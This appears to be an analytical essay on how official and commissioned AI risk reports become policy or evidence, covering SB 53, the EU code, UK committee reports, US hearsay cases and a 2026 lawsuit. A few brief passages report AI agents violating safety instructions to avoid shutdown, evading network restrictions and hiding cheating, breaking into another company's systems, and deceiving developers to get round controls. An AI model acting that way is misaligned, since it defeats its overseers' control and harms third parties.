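| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments | Substantial risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| UN panel's report, July 2026 | The panel's members, broadly | In laboratories, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down |
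| UN panel's brief, September 2026 | The panel | OpenAI's agents evaded network restrictions and tried to hide their cheating |

Three more years of evidence explain part of the difference. But the British government's papers from the week before the declaration were already far more specific, and recorded that experts disagreed about existential threats. The declaration does not mention that disagreement. The word "potential" commits nobody to a view of how likely the harm is, which is probably why governments that disagree about so much else could all accept it.

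Readers can quote the declaration as evidence of what governments themselves have accepted about frontier AI, without the qualifications that the expert reports need. It shows that the signatories thought catastrophic harm possible in 2023, but not how probable they thought it was or how they expected it to happen. Some of the governments that agreed to it, including the American and British ones, have since left office.

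## How does a commissioned report become government policy?

A commissioned report becomes policy only when someone with the power to make policy acts on it. A minister can accept its recommendations in a formal reply, or a legislature can turn them into law. A regulator can accept an outside text as a way of meeting a legal duty. Nobody took any of these steps for the Gladstone plan. When officials do act on a report, they usually adopt its recommendations, often in a weaker form, and say much less about whether it is right about the risks.

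### A reply to each recommendation

The UK government replied about as fully as it could to Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword to the response that he was "happy to endorse it and take the recommendations forward". The government answered each of the 50 recommendations in a table, writing "Agree" beside 47 and "Partially agree" beside two.

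One of those two proposed a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI. The other proposed using the immigration system to attract graduates of leading universities. The government's answer on immigration is odd, because Clifford had asked it only to "explore" the idea, which is all it promised to do for several recommendations it accepted in full. It responded to the remaining recommendation, on reforming the copyright rules for text and data mining, by saying it had launched a consultation, without accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

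The government's commitments varied widely among the recommendations it marked "Agree". On computing power, it made a firm promise to expand the national AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, starting with a new supercomputing facility. But it answered all six recommendations on the planned National Data Library by saying that the technology department, DSIT, would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation". Clifford had wanted the government to rapidly identify at least five valuable public datasets, and it agreed without promising to identify any.

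In at least one case, the government agreed to something milder than Clifford had proposed. He wanted it to require all regulators to report every year on how they had enabled AI innovation. The government wrote "Agree" but said that departments would "request" such reports from regulators with significant AI activities, a commitment it would meet even if a regulator refused.

On AISI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, the government's reply went further than Clifford's recommendation, which was to keep supporting and expanding the institute. The government agreed, but left the amount of money to later spending reviews. It added that it would consult on legislation for the most powerful AI models and intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. The most important commitment in the reply was therefore not in the recommendation.

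That commitment has not yet led to a law on frontier AI. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reported in October 2026 that the government had not introduced its promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers had gained a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it. The January 2025 response promised a consultation, not a bill, so the absence of a bill does not strictly break the commitment.

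The government said it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions by January 2026, but those commitments were sometimes smaller than Clifford's recommendations. Where it had promised to explore an idea, it could presumably meet the commitment by exploring it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) reported slower progress on regulation, where the government had met only half of the recommendations. The firm also wrote that the government had "committed to implementing 50 recommendations", which is too generous, given the two partial agreements and the consultation.

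The high acceptance rate is less surprising given that the plan and the response came out on the same day. Ministers must have read the plan well before the public did, which gave Clifford and the officials time to settle their disagreements privately, though nobody has shown that they did.

A formal response is also easy to undo, because it states the policy of the government that issued it and Parliament does not have to vote on a new policy that contradicts it. By July 2026 Starmer had left office, and DSIT, which had made most of the promises, no longer existed under that name. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, could keep the promises or quietly drop them.

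### From a working group to a statute

A law is harder to drop, and in California a governor's request for advice became one in about a year. According to State Senator Scott Wiener's office, Governor Gavin Newsom set up the expert Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models in September 2024, after vetoing Senate Bill 1047. Wiener had written that bill to make developers of frontier models adopt safety and security protocols. The group released a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September.

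Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, most of them academics at Stanford and Berkeley, wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They named their institutions "for identification purposes only", so the report commits neither university. The governor had asked for advice and remained free to ignore it.

There is unusually good evidence that the report shaped the law. After the report came out, Wiener's office changed the bill to "more closely align" with it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The strongest evidence is the law itself, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in which lawmakers declare that the working group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence".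 They call the report "the Governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy", a slightly misleading name, since outside experts wrote it.

The recommendations did not all survive equally well.

| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model |
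| Protection for whistleblowers | Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Evaluation by third parties | Large frontier developers describe their approach to using outside assessors, and say how far such assessors took part |

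The largest gap is in the last row, since a developer could comply with the law by explaining that it makes little use of outside assessors. Bommasani and colleagues listed third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information-sharing as key ways to increase transparency. Legislators repeated this principle almost word for word in the law's findings but left out third-party evaluations.

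The report's motto was "trust but verify", but critics of the law think it does too little to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group opposed using the law as a national model, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses, but the text of the law supports this criticism. Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

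The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it appears. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. However, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

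### What SB 53 requires on standards

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer only has to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards into its framework. The law doesn't specify the standards or require a company to follow any particular one. In its announcement, the California Governor's Office (2025) put this a little more strongly, saying that companies must describe how they have "incorporated" standards. A company that had considered and rejected a standard could still explain its approach, but it would have trouble describing how it had incorporated that standard.

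The requirement has more force than this suggests, because a large developer must also comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to following an international standard on risk management, for example, the Attorney General can enforce that otherwise voluntary standard against it. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. These rules give a cautious company a reason to limit what it promises in its framework.

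Risk reports can also influence the law without being standards. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise legislators on whether to redefine the law's scope, considering the scientific literature and national and international standards. Lawmakers already read such reports. An earlier California State Assembly analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma of whether to act early on limited evidence or wait until it may be too late. The quotation helped legislators consider the bill, but the findings they enacted do not mention the report, so California did not adopt it.

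### An official judgement that a code is adequate

The European Union used a third method for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was a set of commitments from the start. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, academics, civil society and member states. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter. The experts finished in July 2025. On 1 August the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate, meaning that it properly covered the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models.

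The code remained voluntary after that judgement. Under the AI Act, a provider that signs an adequate code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards are available. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act, and the code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The formal European standards will carry more legal weight, because a company that meets them will be presumed to comply unless the authorities show otherwise. The Act also lets the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through a separate legal act, but the August 2025 assessment was not such an act.

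The safety chapter does direct signatories to outside information about risk, though in fairly general terms. When they list the risks their model could pose, they must consider information from sources such as literature reviews, incident databases and expert interviews. They must also consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office, its scientific panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The chapter gives the international network of AI safety institutes as an example.

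An outside risk report can enter a company's assessment in two ways. Any serious report may turn up in a literature review, and the company then has considerable freedom to decide how much weight to give it. If the AI Office has endorsed the initiative behind a report for this purpose, signatories must take the relevant information into account, but they don't have to agree with it. For example, a company could meet the chapter's requirement at this step by reading a warning about biological weapons and explaining why it does not apply to its own model.

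### Reports that the government must answer

In the UK, Parliament, not the government, appoints parliamentary committees, which question ministers and publish recommendations. Their reports are easy to mistake for government reports. By convention, the government must reply within two months, but it doesn't have to accept the recommendations, and courts don't enforce the deadline.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six members from each House, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It had collected over 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses, including the AI minister. The committee found the law on AI "patchy and confused". It objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. It called for a dedicated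 AI Bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply. Campaigners and academics complained to the Prime Minister in a letter dated 17 November, which the Open Rights Group published on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The group left the complaint unchanged, so the government had probably still not replied by then. The signatories worried that the silence reflected a general neglect of human rights in AI policy. It may, but a change of prime minister in the summer and a reorganisation of departments could also explain the delay.

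The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), or HC 689, appeared on 18 November and is closer in subject to the frontier AI reports. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independently verify companies' safety claims, and stop a release. AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the committee pointed out that this doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

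The committee's conclusions do not become Labour or government policy just because seven of its eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party. By convention, the government has until mid-January 2027 to reply. It had not formally responded by early December.

Two other documents could be mistaken for a government response to HC 689. The first is a letter from the AI minister, Narayan (2026), to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September. Narayan wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed his article from *The Times* as an account of the government's approach to regulation. He was replying to a letter from Byrne and wrote eight weeks before HC 689 came out, so he can't have been responding to its recommendations.

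The second is a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The Prime Minister announced four principles: human control of AI at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification of how they manage risks, and the use of AI for good. Byrne told him that these echoed much of the committee's report. Byrne was right, since HC 689 includes both independent verification and prompt reporting of incidents.

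But the resemblance doesn't show that the government had accepted the report. Burnham attributed his intervention to talks with AI companies and other leaders and to advice from AISI. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before the UK's presidency of the G20, whereas the committee wanted domestic legislation. A government can agree that incidents should be reported quickly but prefer to leave reporting voluntary. Only a formal response would show which of the committee's recommendations the government accepts.

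### Why governments seldom adopt the findings about risk

When a government adopts a report, it usually takes a position on the recommendations but not on the reasoning behind them. Clifford, for example, judged that most experts expected rapid AI progress to continue, and that investing and preparing too little was much riskier than doing too much. He called investing in AI an "asymmetric bet". Much of his plan depends on that judgement, but the government's table has no row for it. Starmer did endorse the plan as a whole, which implies some sympathy with its reasoning, but not agreement with every forecast in it.

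A government can have ordinary reasons to accept a report's recommendations without endorsing its findings. It can put a department in charge of a recommendation and set a deadline, but a finding gives it nothing to carry out. Ministers who disagree about how dangerous AI is can also support the same measure, since a duty to report accidents makes sense whether accidents are common or rare. And a government that formally accepts an alarming estimate will soon have to explain why it isn't doing more.

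California's legislators went further than most, but in cautious language. They found that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also wrote that the working group's report and testimony at their own hearings reflected advances that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". "Could" and "potential" both express possibility, so the wording commits the state to very little. The legislators took the possibility seriously enough to legislate, but did not put a probability on it.

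The EU's assessment is harder to classify. The code requires signatories to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate, and so accepted that a sensible safety process should cover these risks. They did not have to decide how likely any of them was, because they were assessing whether the code covered the duties in the AI Act.

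Ministers seem more willing to take up a finding about risk when it comes from their own staff. The British command paper CP 1019, for example, relied in 2024 on the government's own discussion paper about AI trends. At the November hearing, Burnham read aloud from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. The institute's staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham then told MPs, "That is where we find ourselves today."

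His office published the letter, AI Security Institute (2026), on GOV.UK that afternoon under the label "Correspondence", which doesn't indicate its importance. The prime minister had just used the letter's main finding to explain a change in the government's stance. This gave one sentence about risk more political authority than most commissioned reports ever acquire, although his paraphrase left out the institute's uncertainty.

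## How does the law tell an official finding from an outside report?

The law has no general test for telling an official finding from an outside report. Judges and agencies apply whichever rule governs the question in front of them, so a document can count as official for one purpose and not for another. A disclaimer usually helps a government avoid having a report treated as its own finding, but it gives much less protection to a company that read the report's warnings and ignored them.

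### "Government policy" in the Heathrow case

In 2020 the UK Supreme Court had to decide what "Government policy" meant in the Planning Act 2008. In June 2018 the Transport Secretary had designated a national policy statement supporting a third runway at Heathrow Airport. Such statements set the framework for deciding applications to build major infrastructure, and section 5(8) of the Act requires them to explain how they take account of "Government policy" on climate change. Plan B Earth, a charity, argued that the government was committed to the goals of the Paris climate agreement and that the minister had acted unlawfully by leaving this commitment out.

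The charity relied mainly on remarks by two ministers in the House of Commons in March 2016. Andrea Leadsom, an energy minister, said the government believed it would need to put the Paris goal of net zero emissions into law, and that "the question is not whether, but how we do it". Ten days later Amber Rudd, the Energy and Climate Change Secretary, said much the same. The Court of Appeal gave the words "Government policy" their ordinary meaning and held that these remarks, together with the UK's ratification of the Paris Agreement, showed that the commitment to the agreement was government policy.

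The Supreme Court disagreed. In *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Heathrow Airport Ltd*, Lords Hodge and Sales (2020) wrote for a unanimous court that the phrase refers to policy "cleared by the relevant departments on a government-wide basis", and that the best example would be "a formal written statement of established policy". They allowed that something less formal might count in exceptional circumstances, but only if it was at least "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". They took this minimum from the doctrine of legitimate expectations, under which courts sometimes hold public bodies to their promises.

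The ministers' remarks failed the test. Neither minister mentioned the agreement's temperature targets, and both left open how net zero would become law. Leadsom said there was "an important set of questions to be answered before we do". The judges concluded that the government was still working out its policy.

The judges also had a practical reason for reading the phrase narrowly. Otherwise, civil servants would have to search press statements and Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, for anything a minister had said that someone might call policy. Parliament could not have meant to set ministers such a "bear trap". By this stage nobody was arguing that ratification was enough by itself, and the judges explained that it creates obligations between states, not a commitment in domestic law.

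The same case shows how an outside report can become policy in the legal sense. The independent Airports Commission concluded in July 2015 that a new north-west runway at Heathrow was the best option. The government judged the commission's final report "sound and robust", and that December it accepted the case for expansion. The minister designated the policy statement two and a half years later, after two rounds of consultation and a Commons vote of 415 to 119.

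Plan B Earth pointed out that the commission had tested the rival schemes under a scenario in which the world capped emissions to limit warming to 2°C, and that the minister had used this scenario in his assessment. Hodge and Sales called this irrelevant to the question under section 5(8). A government can therefore use an outside report's assumption in its analysis without adopting it as policy.

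### Would the British AI papers pass?

The judges were interpreting one subsection of a planning law, so their test does not govern AI documents. Applying it to those documents still illustrates how a court might treat similar words in another statute.

The UK's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI would almost certainly not count as government policy. It is a formal written document, but it carries a notice that it does not represent a policy position, which is a very clear qualification. Its sentence about the government's belief in more research sounds like policy but is probably not enough, because Leadsom's statement to MPs about what the government believed it would need to do was not enough either.

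The February 2024 command paper, CP 1019, is a much stronger candidate, because the government presented it to Parliament as a statement of its approach. A court would still have to look at the particular promise. The paper promised to legislate on advanced AI once ministers were confident that it was right to do so, which left open whether they ever would. The ministers in the Heathrow case had at least said that whether to legislate was not in question.

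Andy Burnham's endorsement of AISI's warning in November 2026 would probably fail too, because it was a spoken description of a problem and included no course of action.

### Hearsay and official reports

American courts more often have to decide whether a jury may treat a report as proof of its contents. A report offered for that purpose is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and used to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because lawyers cannot cross-examine a document. The U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) includes an introductory note by the federal rules' drafters, which lists a witness's perception, memory and narration as the things to consider in weighing testimony. Lawyers can probe all three by questioning the witness in court.

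The public records exception in Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party in a civil case use a "record or statement of a public office" that sets out "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation". The other side can keep the record out by showing that the source of the information, or some other circumstance, makes the record untrustworthy.

In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether "factual findings" could include opinions. A Navy training plane had crashed in Alabama in 1982, killing the instructor and her student. Their spouses sued the companies that made and serviced the plane, blaming a loss of engine power, while the companies blamed the pilots. A Navy officer who investigated for the squadron wrote, under the heading "opinions", that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper interval from other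 aircraft.

The justices held that the jury could see this opinion, because a conclusion in an official report is admissible if it is based on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. They doubted that anyone could draw a firm line between facts and opinions. Even the officer's "finding of fact" that the engine was running at reduced power was presumably an inference from the wreckage.

For AI, the exception can therefore cover an agency's conclusions as well as its raw test scores. If CAISI tested a model and concluded that it could help an unskilled person break into a network, the conclusion might be admissible along with the results. A statement that was not based on an investigation would not be admissible. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's claim that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" would be hard to admit for that reason, even though it appeared alongside CAISI's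 results.

The rule's drafters suggested four factors for judging whether a report is trustworthy: how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether someone prepared the report with a lawsuit in mind. The justices mentioned another Navy crash report that a trial judge had excluded because the investigator was too inexperienced for such a complex field. AI evaluation is also complex, and its methods are newer than those of air accident investigation, so an opponent would have many questions to raise about the trustworthiness of an AI evaluation report.

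The second half of the *Beech* decision concerned a long letter in which one of the plaintiffs, John Rainey, argued that engine trouble caused the crash. The companies' lawyers brought out two details from it that seemed to support their own theory, and the trial judge then stopped Rainey's lawyer from asking about the letter's main argument. The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so. When one side uses part of a document in a misleading way, the other side can introduce whatever the jury needs to understand it. A lawyer who reads out an alarming sentence from a disclaimed report should therefore expect the opponent to read out the disclaimer.

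### Staff papers that an agency did not accept

A government employee's opinion is not automatically the government's finding. Benavides (1998), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why in *Smith v. Isuzu Motors Limited*. Jackie Smith, whose son had died in a 1987 Isuzu Trooper, claimed that the vehicle was prone to rolling over. She wanted the jury to see three memoranda by staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

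NHTSA staff had written them while considering a congressman's petition for new stability standards. They supported the methods of the researcher whose work the petition relied on, and who was now one of Smith's expert witnesses. But NHTSA had rejected the petition.

Benavides held that the trial judge could exclude the memoranda. They were not NHTSA's factual findings because they contained "the positions and opinions of individual staff members", which the agency had declined to accept. Smith also argued that they were records of the agency's "activities", another category in the rule. Benavides replied that if preliminary staff opinions could be admitted that way, the limits on official findings would be meaningless. Courts have continued to use the decision, including the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio in *Romans v. Ford Motor Company* (2021).

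CAISI's published evaluations look much more like agency findings than those memoranda did, because the centre issued them in its own name. But if someone did block CAISI from releasing some of its work, as Khanna feared, a litigant who obtained a blocked assessment would have trouble presenting it as the agency's finding, however good the testing was.

### How might a contractor's report fare?

A contractor's disclaimed report, such as the Gladstone action plan, would probably be even harder to admit under this exception. Gladstone AI is not a public office, and the plan carries a notice that its views are not the State Department's. A lawyer could argue that the plan is in substance the department's record because the department ordered it to help carry out its own duties. But the department repeated the denial to the press, and in *Smith* even an agency's own employees could not speak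 for it.

NHTSA had rejected the petition that its staff memoranda supported, while the State Department has never said publicly which of Gladstone's conclusions it accepts. I doubt this difference would make Gladstone's report an official finding. Benavides also relied on earlier decisions that excluded interim and draft documents because the agency had not yet made a finding. The department's silence looks more like the absence of a finding than like agreement with the report.

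Even if the department had formally accepted the report, a judge would still have to consider it part by part. Gladstone's account of what it learned about security at AI laboratories might count as the result of an investigation. Its proposal for a licensing agency would not, because a recommendation is not a finding of fact. The informal estimates of the chance of a catastrophic incident would be especially open to challenge, since they came from people the opposing party could not question.

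The wording of the disclaimer would matter. If an American agency published its own test results with a notice like the one on the British discussion paper, the notice would be weak grounds for excluding the results, since it concerns only policy. The same notice would be nearly enough to make the results fail the Heathrow test. Gladstone's notice is broader and counts against its report under both tests.

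A party that wanted to rely on Gladstone's analysis could instead call one of the authors as an expert witness. The federal rules allow experts to give opinions, and the other side could cross-examine the author about the interviews and the reasoning. The evidence would depend on the author's expertise and methods, and the department's contract would add little.

### When does an agency answer for outside work?

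US agencies must also check the quality of information before they disseminate it, and give people affected by an error a way to seek a correction. These duties come from guidelines that Congress told the Office of Management and Budget to write, which took effect in 2002. An agency therefore has a practical interest in whether someone else's report counts as its own dissemination.

Sponsored distribution counts, as explained earlier, and so does passing on an outsider's work "in a manner that reasonably suggests that the agency agrees" with it. A disclaimer helps prevent that impression. Without one, readers may reasonably think the agency stands behind the research, and the agency may have to deal with their complaints about it.

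A disclaimer prevents confusion but does not change who had the power to approve the text. The notice on Gladstone's report therefore does not settle whether the State Department sponsored its distribution.

An agency can also take on responsibility for a report later. If the department posted the Gladstone report on its website and used a figure from it to justify tighter controls on chip exports, it would have to make sure that the figure met its quality standards. A chip company that thought the figure was wrong could then ask for a correction, though the department might refuse.

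The guidelines do not cover opinions, provided the agency makes clear that it is presenting someone's opinion and not fact or its own view. They also exempt press releases, so an official's enthusiastic summary of a study can avoid a standard that the study itself has to meet.

If a report has passed independent peer review, agencies may generally presume that its information is objective unless someone makes a persuasive case against it. The guidelines give review by scientific journals as an example. Gladstone's workshops with government specialists would not obviously qualify.

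Meeting these standards does not make a report admissible in court. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Suggestion for an amendment to the "trustworthiness" proviso* (2004) proposed linking the evidence rule to the information quality guidelines, but the public records exception contains no such link.

### Proving that a company knew

The hearsay rule only stops people from using a statement to prove that it is true. A lawyer may instead use a report to show that a company had been warned, which lawyers call notice. For that purpose, the report is evidence because it contained the warning and the company saw it. A disclaimer about whose views the report represents doesn't affect this use, because it has no bearing on who read the report.

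The *Beech* decision rested partly on a similar point about purpose. Rainey's lawyer asked him whether his letter gave a loss of power as the cause of the crash. The companies objected that the lawyer was asking for an opinion on the cause. The justices replied that the lawyer was plainly asking what Rainey had written, which Rainey was well placed to answer.

Suppose a ministry pays a contractor for a report, which describes how someone could use an AI model to sabotage a water-treatment plant. The ministry disclaims the report, but a developer's safety team circulates it by email. A year later, someone carries out the attack with the developer's model. The report and the email would help show that the company knew of the danger, and the company could not defend itself by pointing out that the ministry never endorsed the report. The victims would still need other evidence that the model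 made a difference and that the company should have done more. The judge could also tell the jury to use the report only as evidence of what the company knew.

A report is more useful as notice if it is specific and if someone can prove that the company saw it. A general warning about AI and terrorism would do little to show that a company knew about a weakness in water-treatment plants. Proving that a company saw a report may be easier with government-linked reports than with most others. Industry reviewers comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Gladstone interviewed staff at the leading AI companies, but an interview alone is weaker evidence, since the person interviewed may never have read the final text. Companies that sign the EU's code must consider outside information about risk, and California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks, so companies'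 own documents may record which reports they used.

Some disclaimers do limit a document's use in court, particularly those about what the findings cover. Smith also wanted the jury to see a 1996 *Consumer Reports* article that rated the 1995 and 1996 Troopers "not acceptable". The magazine had said the rating did not apply to models from 1994 or earlier, and her son was driving a 1987 model. Benavides held that the article would prove almost nothing about the older car and could easily mislead the jury.

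AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a similar limit because it gives results without naming the models. A plaintiff could use the report to show that developers had been told about weaknesses in AI safeguards generally, but it would be poor evidence that a particular company knew of a defect in one of its models.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* is based on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the groups want a court order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

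The companies' knowledge of the risks is central to the case. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the nonprofits claim that the companies are "knowingly" building technology with catastrophic risks. The best-known evidence comes from the companies themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

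The complaint opens with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and its first footnotes cite news stories and an OpenAI guide to building agents. Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint mentions no government-linked report, but the account is short and the complaint may still cite one.

The nonprofits would have good reason to start with the executives' remarks anyway. Courts generally let a party use an opponent's own statements against it, and a chief executive's public warning is more direct evidence of what the company knew than a report the chief executive may not have read. If the companies dismissed those remarks as speculation, a government-linked report could still help, because it might show that outsiders had given the companies a more detailed warning.

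The case is in a state court, so California's evidence rules apply rather than Federal Rule 803(8). By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response, and the court had not ruled on any of the allegations.

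## What authority does a developer gain by citing each kind of report?

A developer that cites a report gains the support of its evidence and sometimes the authority of the experts behind it. The developer almost never gains a government's approval, because risk reports describe dangers and do not judge how a particular company handles them. Footnotes make this hard to see because they look the same whatever purpose the citation serves.

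A developer can cite a government risk report in its safety framework, or in the report it publishes with a new model, to support a factual claim, show that experts agree, set the baseline for judging how much risk the model adds, or suggest that officials approve of the developer's approach.

| Use of the citation | What can support it | What supports it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | Institute test results, and any report that shows its evidence | Policy papers and ministers' forewords |
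| Expert agreement | Convened reports, where they say that experts agree | A contractor's report, or an officials' paper that experts only reviewed |
| Baseline for added risk | Recent tests of existing models; official definitions of a severe event | Reports older than the models in the comparison |
| Official approval | A government decision about the framework itself | Every kind of risk report |

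The examples below come mostly from documents that developers and their industry body published in 2025 and 2026. The sample is too small to show how common any practice is. None of the examples cites the Gladstone action plan, though some developer may well cite it elsewhere.

### Supporting a factual claim

A factual claim needs evidence, and a disclaimer about whose views a report represents does not weaken the report's evidence. AISI's test results can support a claim about what models did in those tests, and a contractor's survey can support a claim about what respondents said. A convened report mostly summarises other research, so a careful developer would also cite the original study. Policy papers are often a poor source of facts, because a government can announce a sensible policy without publishing much of the evidence for it.

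NVIDIA, best known for its chips, also publishes AI models. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe how the company assesses risk, though it was not developing frontier models at the time. They write that frontier models are hard to assess because people can use them in so many different conditions, and cite the British discussion paper of 2023, which their footnote attributes to "AI Safety Summit (2023)".

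The UK government, not the summit, wrote the paper "to inform discussions" there. Someone who saw only the footnote might think that all the governments at Bletchley Park had agreed to the paper, when even the UK government had said it was not policy. The mistake matters little here, because officials who survey a technical field are a reasonable source for a general technical point. It would matter much more in a sentence about what governments believe.

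Another footnote in the same document correctly credits *Future Risks of Frontier AI* to the Government Office for Science, and the text describes it only as "existing literature". However, Simkin and colleagues say that reviewing this literature "confirmed" their list of hazards, such as cyber-attacks and disinformation. A paper built around possible futures can confirm that other people had thought of the same hazards, but it is weak evidence that any of them is likely.

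### Showing that experts agree

The International AI Safety Report is one of the best sources a developer can cite for expert agreement, because its writers come from many institutions and report where researchers disagree. But the developer has to cite a passage that says experts agree, not the number of contributors, most of whom did not write the text. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an otherwise careful summary, says the report was "authored by over 100 AI experts", which is roughly three times the number of writers. The report also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its industry reviewers, so a developer that cites it as outside confirmation may have commented on it before publication.

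Gladstone's plan is much weaker for this purpose, since interviewing people does not show that they agree with you.

Natasha Crampton of Microsoft credits the International AI Safety Report accurately in a LinkedIn article, *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*. She calls it a "synthesis of research" and thanks the UK government, Bengio and the scientific contributors for their "foundational investment" in it, without implying that any government agreed with the findings. She adds that the report "should compel us" to invest in more research. The report contains no recommendations, and her wording makes it clear enough that this one is hers. The article is not a safety framework, though, so it doesn't show how Microsoft uses the report when it assesses a model.

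Companies can also cite their agreement with one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members by mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds at which members' frameworks call for more safeguards against cyber-attacks. Most of these thresholds concern either AI that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or AI that carries out whole attacks by itself.

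The forum says at the start that its report draws on discussions among member firms and describes an "emerging industry consensus", which is fair. A few pages later, the forum calls the same overlap between frameworks "an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community", which is a far larger group. Security experts elsewhere may think the same, but six companies' thresholds can't show that. The forum could support the broader claim by citing a convened report, provided that report contained a finding about what experts outside the companies think.

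### Setting a baseline for added risk

Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. The result depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a fixed baseline, which is the world at a chosen date, such as 2023, and a moving baseline, which is whatever tools are available now, including other companies' models.

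Fixed baselines are consistent, but a developer that keeps to one may fall behind rivals that don't. Moving baselines allow what the forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each of ten new models makes a certain kind of attack 5% more likely than it was just before that model's release. Every developer could truthfully say its own model added little, but together the models would have made the attack about 63% more likely.

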